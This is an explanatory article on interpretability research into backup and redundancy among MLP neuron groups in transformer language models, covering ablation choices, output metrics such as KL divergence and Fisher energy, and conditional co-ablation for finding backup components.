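# Backup and Redundancy Among MLP Neuron Groups in Transformer Language Models

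## What are MLP neuron groups, and what would count as a backup?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It consists of attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, and small groups of them can perform a recognisable function, such as favouring words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". Sometimes several groups do the same work all the time, and perhaps one group sometimes takes over when another fails. These cases are hard to tell apart because the usual experiment, switching a group off and observing the prediction, can give the same result in both.

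### From text to a prediction

The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $\pi$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\pi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pi_j}}$$

Only differences between logits affect the model's output probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 2, the first token is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the second, whatever the other logits are.

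Between tokens and logits, the model maintains one long vector for each position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind study of a model with seven billion parameters, write this running sum as

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

where $z^l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a^l$ the attention output and $m^l$ the MLP output. Nothing overwrites the stream. A later component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

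An attention layer is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from earlier positions and adds the result to the residual stream. Most of what researchers know about backups comes from studying heads, especially the backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits. RMSNorm, the simplest version of normalisation, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its entries and rescales each coordinate by a learned factor; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Attention and MLP layers normalise their inputs too. The division makes each component's effect depend on what the others contribute. Removing a large contribution from the stream usually shrinks the divisor, so everything left counts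 for a little more, even though no other component has changed what it adds.

### What one neuron adds

An MLP layer takes the normalised stream vector $x$, expands it into a longer hidden vector $h$, and projects that back to the width of the stream. In its plain form, which GPT-2 uses,

$$h = \phi(xW_{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad m = hW_{\text{out}} + b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that lets large positive values through and presses negative ones towards zero. Newer models tend to use a gated form. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gives it for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2:

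$$h = \phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}, \qquad m = hW_{\text{down}}$$

The sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so one projection of the input acts as a volume control on another.

The last step is linear in both forms. The output is therefore a sum over neurons, plus a constant where the layer has one:

$$m = \sum_j h_j w_j + b$$

Here $w_j$ is the $j$-th row of the output matrix, which is fixed after training, while $h_j$ varies with the text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the sum as a kind of memory in which each neuron has a key (the input pattern that makes $h_j$ large) and a value (the vector $w_j$ that it then adds). The hidden vector is typically four times as wide as the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse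 Autoencoders* (2025), so there are many of these key-value pairs.

A neuron is one coordinate of $h$. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines it as one coordinate of the input to the down-projection, so in a gated MLP the neuron is the product after gating, not either factor alone.

An experimenter can therefore remove any set $S$ of neurons exactly. Setting $h_j$ to zero for every neuron in $S$ changes the layer's output by exactly $-\sum_{j \in S} h_j w_j$, because the layer's other neurons depend only on $x$ and keep their values. Replacing each $h_j$ with an average, or with its value from another text, alters the same terms of the sum. The same reasoning covers attention heads, which also add their outputs to the stream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines its test for backups for any unit with an additive contribution,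 but applies it only to heads.

This exactness holds only within the layer. Later layers receive a changed residual stream and may produce different outputs in response, so a backup could act there.

### Neuron groups

A neuron group is any set of MLP neurons, in one layer or several, that an experimenter removes or keeps together. The neurons need not share a function, and most randomly chosen sets have no identifiable one. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups with a shared function in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model by Meta, by linking neurons that repeatedly ranked among the most influential for the same prompts. The group behind the "an" example has six neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14, out of 86,016 neurons in those six layers. Among the other groups,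 nine neurons in nine layers determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", 42 neurons in four layers take part in multiplication, and two neurons in a single late layer lower the probability of "fraction".

Whether redundancy lies between neuron groups or inside one depends partly on where the groups' boundaries are drawn. The method used to find a group sets its boundary, which can be too wide or too narrow. Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. One question was a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a simpler question, whose answer is "Simba", switched the model's answer to "Simba". In the model Qwen3-1.7B, four of the 12 were enough. A boundary would be too narrow if six neurons shared a function and an experimenter found only three of them. The other three would look like a separate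 group that backs up the first, though a wider search would have counted all six as one group.

### Two groups, A and B

In a test for backups, the primary group is the one that carries out the function in the intact model and that the experimenter removes first. A backup is a group whose removal has little effect while the primary group is present but a large effect once the primary group is gone. This definition doesn't specify what the backup was doing before the primary group was removed. It may have been doing the same work all along, which is called parallel redundancy, or its output may change because of the removal and make up for the loss, which is called recruitment. Self-repair is the general term for later components offsetting the effect of a removal.

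A toy example shows how little the losses alone reveal. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of groups A and B, and let $y$ be the strength of the function at the model's output, equal to 1 in the intact model. Consider three ways of wiring them:

- Independent halves: $a = b = 0.5$, and $y = a + b$.
- Duplicates: $a = b = 1$, but the readout saturates, so that $y = \min(1, a + b)$.
- Takeover: $a = 1$ and B is silent. If A fails, $b$ rises to 1. Again $y = a + b$.

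| Arrangement | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | B's own output when A goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | stays at 0.5 |
| Duplicates | 0 | 0 | 1 | stays at 1 |
| Takeover | 0 | 0 | 1 | rises from 0 to 1 |

Duplicates and takeover give identical losses. A more refined summary of the same losses does not help either. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measures how far two groups depart from simple addition by

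$$I_{AB} = \Delta(A+B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B)$$

where $\Delta$ is the damage from removing whatever stands in the brackets. The halves give 0; duplicates and takeover both give 1. Rearranged, $I_{AB}$ is the amount by which B's removal costs more once A is gone. So it identifies B as a backup, in the sense just defined, and can go no further.

The last column of the table distinguishes duplicates from takeover, and filling it in requires measurements inside the model. McGrath and colleagues made this comparison for whole layers by recording how much each layer contributed to the logit of the predicted token before and after ablating one attention layer. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed substantially more after the ablation, so they describe active self-repair as well as redundancy. An experimenter can also remove A while freezing B at its output from the intact model.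 The function then survives if A and B are duplicates, but disappears if B takes over only when A is removed, because freezing keeps B inactive.

Philosophers of causation have long called the two arrangements overdetermination and preemption. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these terms to neural networks, using a stock example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks strike together, the shattering is overdetermined, as with the duplicates. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would otherwise have broken the bottle, hers preempts his, as A does B in the takeover case. Mueller claims that removing components one at a time would still find the primary cause under preemption and miss only the backup, but in the toy model this method misses both. The claim holds only if the takeover is incomplete, so that removing A still does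 some damage. The compensation that McGrath and colleagues saw was partial in this way.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe similar cases as logic gates. Independent halves form an ADDER gate, and duplicates form an OR gate. They add an AND gate, where both inputs are necessary and the losses would be 1, 1, 1. They argue that the standard search, which corrupts parts of a working model and keeps the parts whose corruption hurts, cannot recover an OR gate completely. A search that starts from a fully corrupted run and restores one part at a time does recover it. With the duplicates, for example, restoring either A or B alone brings $y$ back to 1.

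### How clean are the cases in practice?

Real groups may not fit into just one row. In 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstration of strict overdetermination in a language model, and he expected most shared causes to add up, each with a measurable effect. Shilov and colleagues have since reported that removing any one of the six individual neurons in the "an" group barely changes the prediction, while removing several at once can disrupt it badly. This pattern, which they call "redundant voting", is close to that of the duplicates.

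The scale of measurement can also move a case from one row to another, because softmax saturates. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the correct one leads by 8 logits, with groups A and B each contributing 4. In logits, the two contributions are independent and equal. The probability of the correct token, however, is 0.9997 with both groups present, 0.982 with either one missing, and 0.5 with both missing. Someone who looked only at probabilities would take the groups for near-duplicates.

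Recruitment, unlike parallel redundancy, requires B to lie downstream of A. McGrath and colleagues point out that removing A cannot change the output of any layer that isn't downstream of it. Two groups in the same MLP layer therefore cannot recruit one another, and any redundancy between them must be parallel. In a group like the six "an" neurons, which are spread over a dozen layers, only neurons in later layers than the removed one could respond to its absence.

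Even a change in B's output needs careful interpretation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) object that complete removal tests only one point. In the toy model, B might follow the rule $b = 1 - a$ at every strength of A, or it might stay at zero until A has almost vanished and then switch on. Removing A entirely gives $b = 1$ under both rules, but halving A gives 0.5 under the first and 0 under the second. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of neurons that support a true-or-false verdict in four models, and for 68 of 81 downstream units (MLP neurons among them) the response fitted a straight line. They interpret this to mean that the compensating unit already counteracts the primary one in the intact model, with the same fixed coefficient as after removal. This still counts as recruitment as the term is used here, because the unit's own output changes.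 But Ahmad and colleagues deny that the removal creates a new capacity to respond.

Backup complicates what people can conclude from removing neurons. A group can look unimportant because others cover for it, and Gong and colleagues note that standard methods may underrate both the primary component and its backup. Deleting a group to remove knowledge or a behavior from a model may also fail, because the function may survive in other neurons. If those neurons are duplicates, a careful search of the intact model could find them because they are already active, but a silent backup would not show up until the primary group was removed.

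## How is a group removed, and how is the effect on output probabilities measured?

To remove a neuron from a running model, an experimenter has to write another number over its activation, because the layer's output matrix needs a number in every place. The result depends on which number goes in and on how the experimenter measures the damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, counts both among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. If a value $h_j^*$ replaces the activation $h_j$ of each neuron in a group $S$, the layer's output changes by

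$$-\sum_{j \in S} (h_j - h_j^*)\, w_j$$

To compare the options, we can split each activation into its average over a reference set of texts and its deviation from that average on the current text, $h_j(x) = \mu_j + \delta_j(x)$. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads, and it works equally well for neurons.

### What to write into the neurons

Zero ablation sets $h_j^* = 0$, which removes both the average $\mu_j$ and the deviation from it. It shows whether the model depends on the neuron's contribution in any way. Later layers learned their weights with $\mu_j$ always present, so they may work badly without it even if the neuron carries no information about the text. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an argument by Neel Nanda about a head that adds 100 to the residual stream for every input. Zeroing that head could ruin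 the model's performance even though its output never varies.

Mean ablation sets $h_j^* = \mu_j$, which removes only the neuron's deviation from its mean, so it measures how much the neuron's variation matters. The result depends on the text used to compute the mean. If the prompt asks for the capital of France, using averages over general text removes whatever the neurons contribute to answering questions about capitals, including the question format. Using averages over other capital questions keeps that shared contribution and removes only what distinguishes France from countries such as Sweden or Peru. The mean may also be a value the neuron never takes, such as 2 for a neuron that is always at either 0 or 4. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found a neuron with two peaks, neither at zero, and proposed setting neurons to their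 most frequent value instead. However, they studied neurons that are coordinates inside attention layers, most of which cluster around zero.

Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another text, usually one picked at random. The new value is one that really occurs, but it carries information about the wrong text. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm that any replacement can do. Deletion removes information about the actual input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes later layers treat the input as a different one or contradicts what they receive from elsewhere. A random draw also adds noise. When Gong and colleagues compared a head's effect before and after another removal, they drew one replacement per head and used it in both conditions, so that variation between draws could not be mistaken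 for a change in importance.

Patching also copies a real activation, but from a prompt chosen for its content, as with the *Lion King* riddle. It tests whether the group can carry the difference between two prompts to the output, not whether the model needs the group. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that every single patch can flip a decision while no single ablation does. For example, if two neurons each add 0.5 to the correct answer's lead of 1, zeroing one leaves a lead of 0.5, and the answer stands. Patching one with a value of −1 from an opposite prompt gives −0.5, and the answer flips. An experimenter who only patched would therefore conclude that each neuron is decisive, while one who only zeroed would conclude that each is dispensable and could search for a backup that does not exist.

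*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a few directions in activation space can also work through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, although Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is. The same review cites evidence that interactions between components distort patching estimates more as the patched activation moves further from the original.

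The experimenter must also choose the token positions at which to make each of these replacements. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed neurons at every position. The choice matters in a test for backups because the same neurons may have fired at earlier tokens, and attention layers can carry their output to the end of the prompt. A function that survives an ablation at the last token may therefore depend on the ablated group's output at earlier tokens rather than on a backup.

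### Freezing

Freezing a component at its intact output distinguished duplicates from takeover in the toy example, and Gong and colleagues turn it into a measurement. For a primary set $S$ and a unit $u$, they define the repair that $u$ carries as

$$\text{repair}(u \mid S) = m(S \text{ removed}) - m(S \text{ removed},\ u \text{ frozen})$$

where $m$ is the margin of the correct answer. If the value is positive, the response of $u$ was propping up the answer. If it is negative, the response was making the damage worse. A value of zero fits an irrelevant component, but it also fits a duplicate that carries on as before.

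Freezing can also trace how damage spreads. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) overwrote the output of a model's first MLP layer with its output on another prompt, then froze the late attention and MLP layers at their original outputs. The freezing undid 82% of the disturbance, measured as the squared change in margin. So the late layers were passing the error on, because freezing a backup would have increased the damage.

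A large loss from freezing a component doesn't show that the component is a backup, because a frozen component no longer responds to its inputs and its output may still include a part that depended on $S$. When Gong and colleagues froze eight heads whose activity correlated with that of the primary heads, the margin fell by 1.97 logits, compared with 0.90 for the eight heads that their own method picked. But removing the correlated heads reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely than removing the heads their method picked.

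### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced the output of each attention head or whole MLP layer in GPT-2 small. Their task had prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. All four methods delete the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to spoofing. The best constant is also biased, because they tuned it on the task. It can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, so the remaining damage reflects only what varies between them.

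Replacing a component's output with values from another prompt can also do more damage than zeroing it. In tests by Guo and colleagues, swapping the first MLP layer's output this way disturbed factual recall in GPT-2 small 2.3 times as much as zeroing it. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the layer's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first place to 95th. In late MLP layers, zeroing did about as much damage as swapping, or more. These tests covered whole layers, and a group of a dozen neurons may not behave the same way.

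The choice of replacement value can matter even more in a test that keeps one circuit (a set of components thought to carry out a task) and replaces everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that 33% of predictions survived when the other components were replaced with zeros and 3% when they were replaced with resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better than it is because they also remove the components that work against the answer.

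Zero and mean ablation usually give similar results when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the two methods' results in five models where this is the case, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, and arithmetic performance fell by about 60% with zero ablation and 55% with mean ablation.

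Li and Subramani provide the most direct comparison of zero and mean ablation for MLP neurons. They identified neurons that recur across a task's examples and removed them in five models of up to four billion parameters. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they selected the neurons, and their conclusions held under both types of ablation.

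Researchers have not settled on a standard way to replace the activations of removed neurons. *GKnow* (2026), a study of neurons involved in gender bias, warns that both zeros and means can create activations that never occurred in training. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zeros for neurons because means gave more variable results. Resampling experiments also differ in where they get the replacement values. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced half the attention neurons of the model Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to about 50% with means and 48% with zeros, but to between 18% and 27% with values from random or machine-generated text. Values from a prompt in the same format would be a much milder intervention.

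### Margin, probability and KL divergence

After the intervention, the experimenter has two sets of logits, $z_0$ from the intact model and $z_S$ from the model without the group. Let $p$ and $q$ be the corresponding probabilities. The logit margin compares the correct token $c$ with one chosen alternative $w$:

$$m = z_c - z_w, \qquad \Delta(S) = m_0 - m_S$$

Yavuz divides the loss $\Delta(S)$ by the intact margin $m_0$. A value of 1 means a tie, and a value above 1 means the alternative now scores higher. The margin does not account for any other tokens.

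The change in the correct token's probability, $p_c - q_c$, is easier to interpret but saturates. For small changes in that token's logit, its probability changes by $p_c(1 - p_c)$ per logit, which is 0.25 when $p_c = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p_c = 0.99$. Accuracy is coarser still, since it changes only when the top token changes.

KL divergence uses the whole vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

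It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Unlike the margin, it has no sign, so it measures how much the prediction changed but not whether the correct answer became more or less likely.

### Fisher energy

Gong and colleagues measure the change in logits directly. Let $v = z_0 - z_S$ be the logits lost at each token. Fisher energy is

$$v^\top F v, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

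This expands to $\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \left(\sum_i p_i v_i\right)^2$, the variance of the logit changes with each token weighted by its intact probability. If every logit falls by the same amount, the variance is zero, which is correct because such a shift doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

The link to KL divergence follows from scaling the change by a factor $\alpha$. If $q$ is the softmax of $z_0 - \alpha v$, then

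$$q_i = \frac{p_i e^{-\alpha v_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{-\alpha v_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \alpha \sum_i p_i v_i + \ln \sum_j p_j e^{-\alpha v_j}$$

For small $\alpha$, the logarithm expands to $-\alpha \sum_i p_i v_i + \tfrac{\alpha^2}{2} v^\top F v$ plus terms of order $\alpha^3$. The linear terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top F v$$

With $\alpha = 1$, Fisher energy is twice the second-order approximation to the KL divergence.

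Suppose three tokens have intact probabilities $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, where the first is correct and the second is the chosen alternative. If an ablation lowers the first token's logit by one, then $v = (1, 0, 0)$ and the Fisher energy is $0.7 - 0.7^2 = 0.21$. Half of that is 0.105, and the exact KL divergence is $0.7 + \ln(0.7e^{-1} + 0.3)$, or about 0.116. The table includes three other changes to the same prediction.

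| Change in logits | Change in margin | First token's probability afterwards | Exact KL | Half the Fisher energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token loses 1 | −1 | 0.46 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| First token gains 1 | +1 | 0.86 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| First and second tokens each lose 2 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.294 | 0.180 |
| First token loses 10 | −10 | 0.0001 | 5.80 | 10.5 |

In the third row, both tokens in the margin fall together, so the margin doesn't change, but a third token rises from 10% to 45% and becomes the model's top prediction. KL divergence reflects this change, and so does Fisher energy, though it understates the size. Someone who measured only the margin would conclude that the group did nothing, or that something had compensated for its removal. The second row shows a weakness of KL divergence, which is similar whether a removal helps or hurts the correct answer. Gong and colleagues therefore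 report both the margin and the KL divergence, and also measure KL on unrelated text to see whether a removal has damaged the model in general.

The last row lies far outside the range of the approximation. Gong and colleagues use Fisher energy to measure the observed logit changes, always weighted by the intact probabilities, and don't claim that it equals KL for a full ablation. These fixed weights are useful in a search for backups. In the earlier two-token example, groups A and B each contributed 4 logits independently to a lead of 8. Removing B lowers the lead by 4 logits whether or not A is there, so its Fisher energy is the same both times. But removing B raises KL by 0.016 with A present and by 0.67 once A is gone, which would make an independent group look like a backup.

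But Fisher energy can underestimate the effect of an ablation when it greatly raises the logit of a token that was very unlikely under the intact model. For example, if an ablation raises a token's logit by 12, the token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to 0.94. The exact KL divergence is then 2.85, but half the Fisher energy is only 0.007.

### Twelve neurons with nothing to say about Paris

In the first of two studies by Yavuz, reported in a single-author preprint, the result depended on both the value written into the neurons and the controls. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", after three worked examples. Yavuz selected 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21. Six had the largest measured effect when zeroed one at a time, and the other six ranked next by a gradient-based estimate. Yavuz measured the margin between the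 two option letters.

Zeroing all 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 30%. Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0%. The drop in margin from removing any subset was almost exactly the sum of the drops from removing each member alone ($R^2 = 0.99$), and no pair of neurons interacted noticeably. The ranking of subsets held for rephrased questions. The same neuron in layer 14 was the strongest for all ten questions, and it remained the strongest when Yavuz swapped the options. On ten new questions, zeroing the original group cut the margin by 24%.

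Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the effect vanished. Using values from questions with the same correct letter, or the mean over other questions, changed the margin by 0%. Using values from questions with the other letter changed it by about 1% in the model's favour.

The reason is that these activations hardly vary. Their median size was 2.53, while the median deviation from a neuron's average on the other questions was 0.12, about a twentieth of that. In the notation above, $\mu_j$ is large and $\delta_j$ is close to zero. Zeroing a neuron removes all of $h_j w_j$ from the layer's output, but swapping in its value from another question changes that term only slightly. Since the effects in this group add up almost perfectly, a change one-twentieth the size should reduce the margin by roughly a twentieth of 27%, or about 1%, which is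 close to what Yavuz measured. The reduction should be even smaller if the neurons' deviations partly cancel.

So the answer depends on a steady signal from these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris specifically. It is unclear what the signal does. If it always favored the letter A, it would help when A is correct and hurt when B is, so it presumably acts through later layers, perhaps by putting them in a suitable state for this format.

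The selection method probably made such a result more likely. Yavuz chose neurons by the effect of zeroing them, which favours neurons with large, constant activations that the model relies on. Li and Subramani scored neurons partly by how much their activations differ between a prompt and an altered version with another answer, and a neuron with constant activation scores zero on that measure. They also took the averages for mean ablation from the altered prompts, which preserved the task format. Relative to removing random neurons, removing their selected neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 49% of the intact accuracy with both zeros and means under one scoring method, and by 50% with zeros and 45% with means under the other.

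Yavuz's study is small, with one 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20 questions, interventions only at the last token, and one random group per question. Yavuz discloses that the original plan was to count a subset as effective if it removed half the margin. No subset did, so Yavuz instead set the threshold relative to the whole group's effect. The correct option stayed ahead throughout, so a test based on accuracy would have missed the group.

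### Controls for a test of neuron groups

Removing random neurons, matched to the group in number and layer, shows whether removing the group does more damage than any removal of that size would. A single random sample doesn't show how much the damage varies between samples, and most of the sampled neurons may be nearly inactive on the prompt. To guard against the second problem, Yavuz added a comparison group of neurons with high activations and low estimated effects.

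A content-matched control replaces the same neurons' values with their values from other prompts of the same format. The capital-question group failed this check. By contrast, in Yavuz's second study, on two-step riddles, giving the neurons selected by zeroing their values from other riddles did about as much damage as setting them to zero.

As a third comparison, Li and Subramani removed the components found for a different task. For heads and whole MLP layers, this did almost as much harm as removing the task's own components, even though most of these circuits had beaten the random control. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points under one selection method. For neurons, the difference was 29 points when activations were replaced with zeros and 36 when they were replaced with means.

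A test for backups needs these controls at both steps. If the experimenter zeroes a primary group with a large constant output, a component that then becomes important may be making up for the missing constant, so the experimenter should repeat the test with resampled values. If resampling the primary group does no damage, one possible reason is a backup, and another is that the group's activations hardly differ between prompts. The experimenter can check for the second by recording the activations before removing anything.

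## How can a backup be told from an irrelevant group?

While the primary group is working, a backup can give exactly the same measurements as a group that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while the primary group is present and 0 once it is gone. Two candidates, $b$ and $n$, are both active, with $a_b = a_n = 1$, and the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\right] w$$

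Here $w$ is the change in the logits that makes up the function, and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. The activation of $n$ does not appear, so $n$ is irrelevant.

With the primary group present, the bracket equals 1 for any $a_b$, so zeroing $b$ changes nothing. Zeroing $n$ also changes nothing. The gradient of the logits with respect to $a_b$, $(1-q)w$, is zero too. Without the primary group, the bracket reduces to $a_b$, so zeroing $b$ removes $w$ completely, while zeroing $n$ still changes nothing.

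The first of two propositions is therefore that any score using only a candidate's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must give $b$ and $n$ the same value. This is a worst case, which shows that such a pair can exist, but real backups may leave traces in the intact model that a search can use. The three measurements also leave out the weights, and anyone who could read the formula from the weights would see that $b$ is a backup.

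### Measuring each candidate twice

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, measures a candidate's effect once with the primary set present and once with it removed. Let $z_0$ be the intact logits and $z_M$ the logits after removing a set $M$. For a primary set $S$ and a candidate $u$, the two effects are

$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

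The score is the difference between their Fisher energies:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\mathcal{E}(v)$ is the average of $v^\top F v$ over the prompts. This is the conditional growth of $u$. In the example above it is $\mathcal{E}(w)$ for $b$ and zero for $n$.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and store its logits and probabilities.
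2. Remove each candidate on its own and compute the energy of the change in logits.
3. Remove the whole primary set at once and store the new logits as a second reference.
4. With the primary set still removed, remove each candidate in turn and compute the energy of the change from the second reference.
5. Subtract the energy in step 2 from the energy in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

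The method needs no gradients or correct answers, but the experimenter has to supply the primary set. It takes two scans over the candidates plus two reference runs, or $2|U| + 2$ passes for $|U|$ candidates. In Gong and colleagues' tests, with 48 prompts and one GPU, the method took 5.7 seconds for the heads of GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. At the same rate, scanning each of the Llama model's 458,752 MLP neurons separately would take about 45 hours. There are too many possible groups of neurons to scan them all, so the experimenter also has to choose the candidate groups beforehand. Gong and colleagues ran the method on 96 slices of adjacent MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, but only to check the implementation.

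Gong and colleagues used heads for their main test because GPT-2 small has known backup heads. Wang and colleagues had earlier identified three primary heads and eight backups for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Gong and colleagues scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by their effect in the intact model scored 0.60, ranking them by their effect after the primary heads were removed scored 0.76, and ranking them by the difference scored 0.94. Subtraction helps because a head that already mattered in the intact model also has a large effect after the removal, and would otherwise rank alongside the backups.

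The test could be circular, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the primary heads. Gong and colleagues therefore chose a second set of five likely backups without removing anything, picking heads that attended to the right name and could copy it but contributed little to the answer directly. On this set, conditional growth scored 0.98 and the effect in the intact model scored 0.44.

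### What the difference contains

The interaction $I_{AB}$ from the toy model explains why the subtraction works. Suppose the removals affect only the logit of the correct token, which has an intact probability of 0.7. Removing group A lowers this logit by 0.5, removing B lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 3.5. Then

$$I_{AB} = 3.5 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 2.8$$

Once A has been removed, removing B has an effect of $3.5 - 0.5 = 3.0$, which is its original effect of 0.2 plus the interaction. The score is the squared effect multiplied by $p(1-p) = 0.21$, so the conditional growth of B is $0.21 \times (3.0^2 - 0.2^2) \approx 1.88$.

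A primary set with several members can interact with the candidate in more ways. For any set $T$, define

$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|}\, \delta z_R$$

This is the part of the joint effect of $T$ that no smaller subset accounts for. The effect of removing a set $M$ is the sum of $I_T$ over all non-empty subsets $T$ of $M$. A candidate's effect after the removal of $S$ is $\delta z_{S \cup \{u\}} - \delta z_S$, and every interaction that does not involve $u$ occurs in both terms and cancels. What remains is one term for each subset $R$ of the primary set, including the empty one:

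$$\delta z_{u|S} = \sum_{R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

The term for the empty subset is the candidate's own effect, $\delta z_u$. Subtracting it leaves the candidate's interactions with every part of the primary set. This second proposition is exact. Two scans give the total of these interactions without the need to measure each one separately, although terms with opposite signs can cancel.

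Which interactions count depends on the choice of $S$. Suppose three duplicates, A, B and C, each output 1, and the readout is $y = \min(1, a + b + c)$. Removing any one or two leaves $y$ unchanged, and removing all three lowers it by 1. Every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the three-way interaction is 1. If only A is in the primary set, B has no conditional growth, because C alone keeps $y$ at 1. The experimenter can detect B only by putting both A and C in the primary set, or by treating B and C as one candidate.

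The method can miss a backup that has its own backup. The six "an" MLP neurons already compensate for one another when only one is missing, so a neuron-by-neuron scan could miss a backup group that works the same way.

### What positive growth can mean

In the proof, the activation of $b$ is 1 both before and after the primary group is removed. Only the downstream use of that activation changes. For values of 0 and 1, the bracket $q + (1-q)a_b$ is "$q$ or $a_b$", the OR gate that Chen and colleagues use for duplicates. Gong and colleagues describe $b$ as dormant, but it is dormant only in the sense that removing it has no effect. Conditional growth therefore detects parallel redundancy as well as recruitment. An earlier version of their preprint required a pure backup to have zero activation in the intact model. That requirement excludes duplicates from the definition, but duplicates still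 get a positive score.

Growth can also come from a component that works against the correct answer. Fisher energy squares the change in logits, so it doesn't distinguish removals that hurt the correct answer from those that help it. In the earlier version of the preprint, four of the ten heads with the highest growth were documented backups. Once the primary heads were gone, removing one of these four lowered the margin by 0.21 on average. Removing one of the other six raised it by 0.12 on average, so those heads generally weren't supporting the correct answer. Experimenters should therefore check how removing each high-scoring candidate changes the margin.

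Squaring can also make a backup harder to detect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of GPT-2 small's backup heads lowers the margin by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the primary heads are removed. Measured on the margin alone, its squared effect falls from 0.13 to 0.06, so its growth would be negative even though the head has switched from hurting the answer to supporting it.

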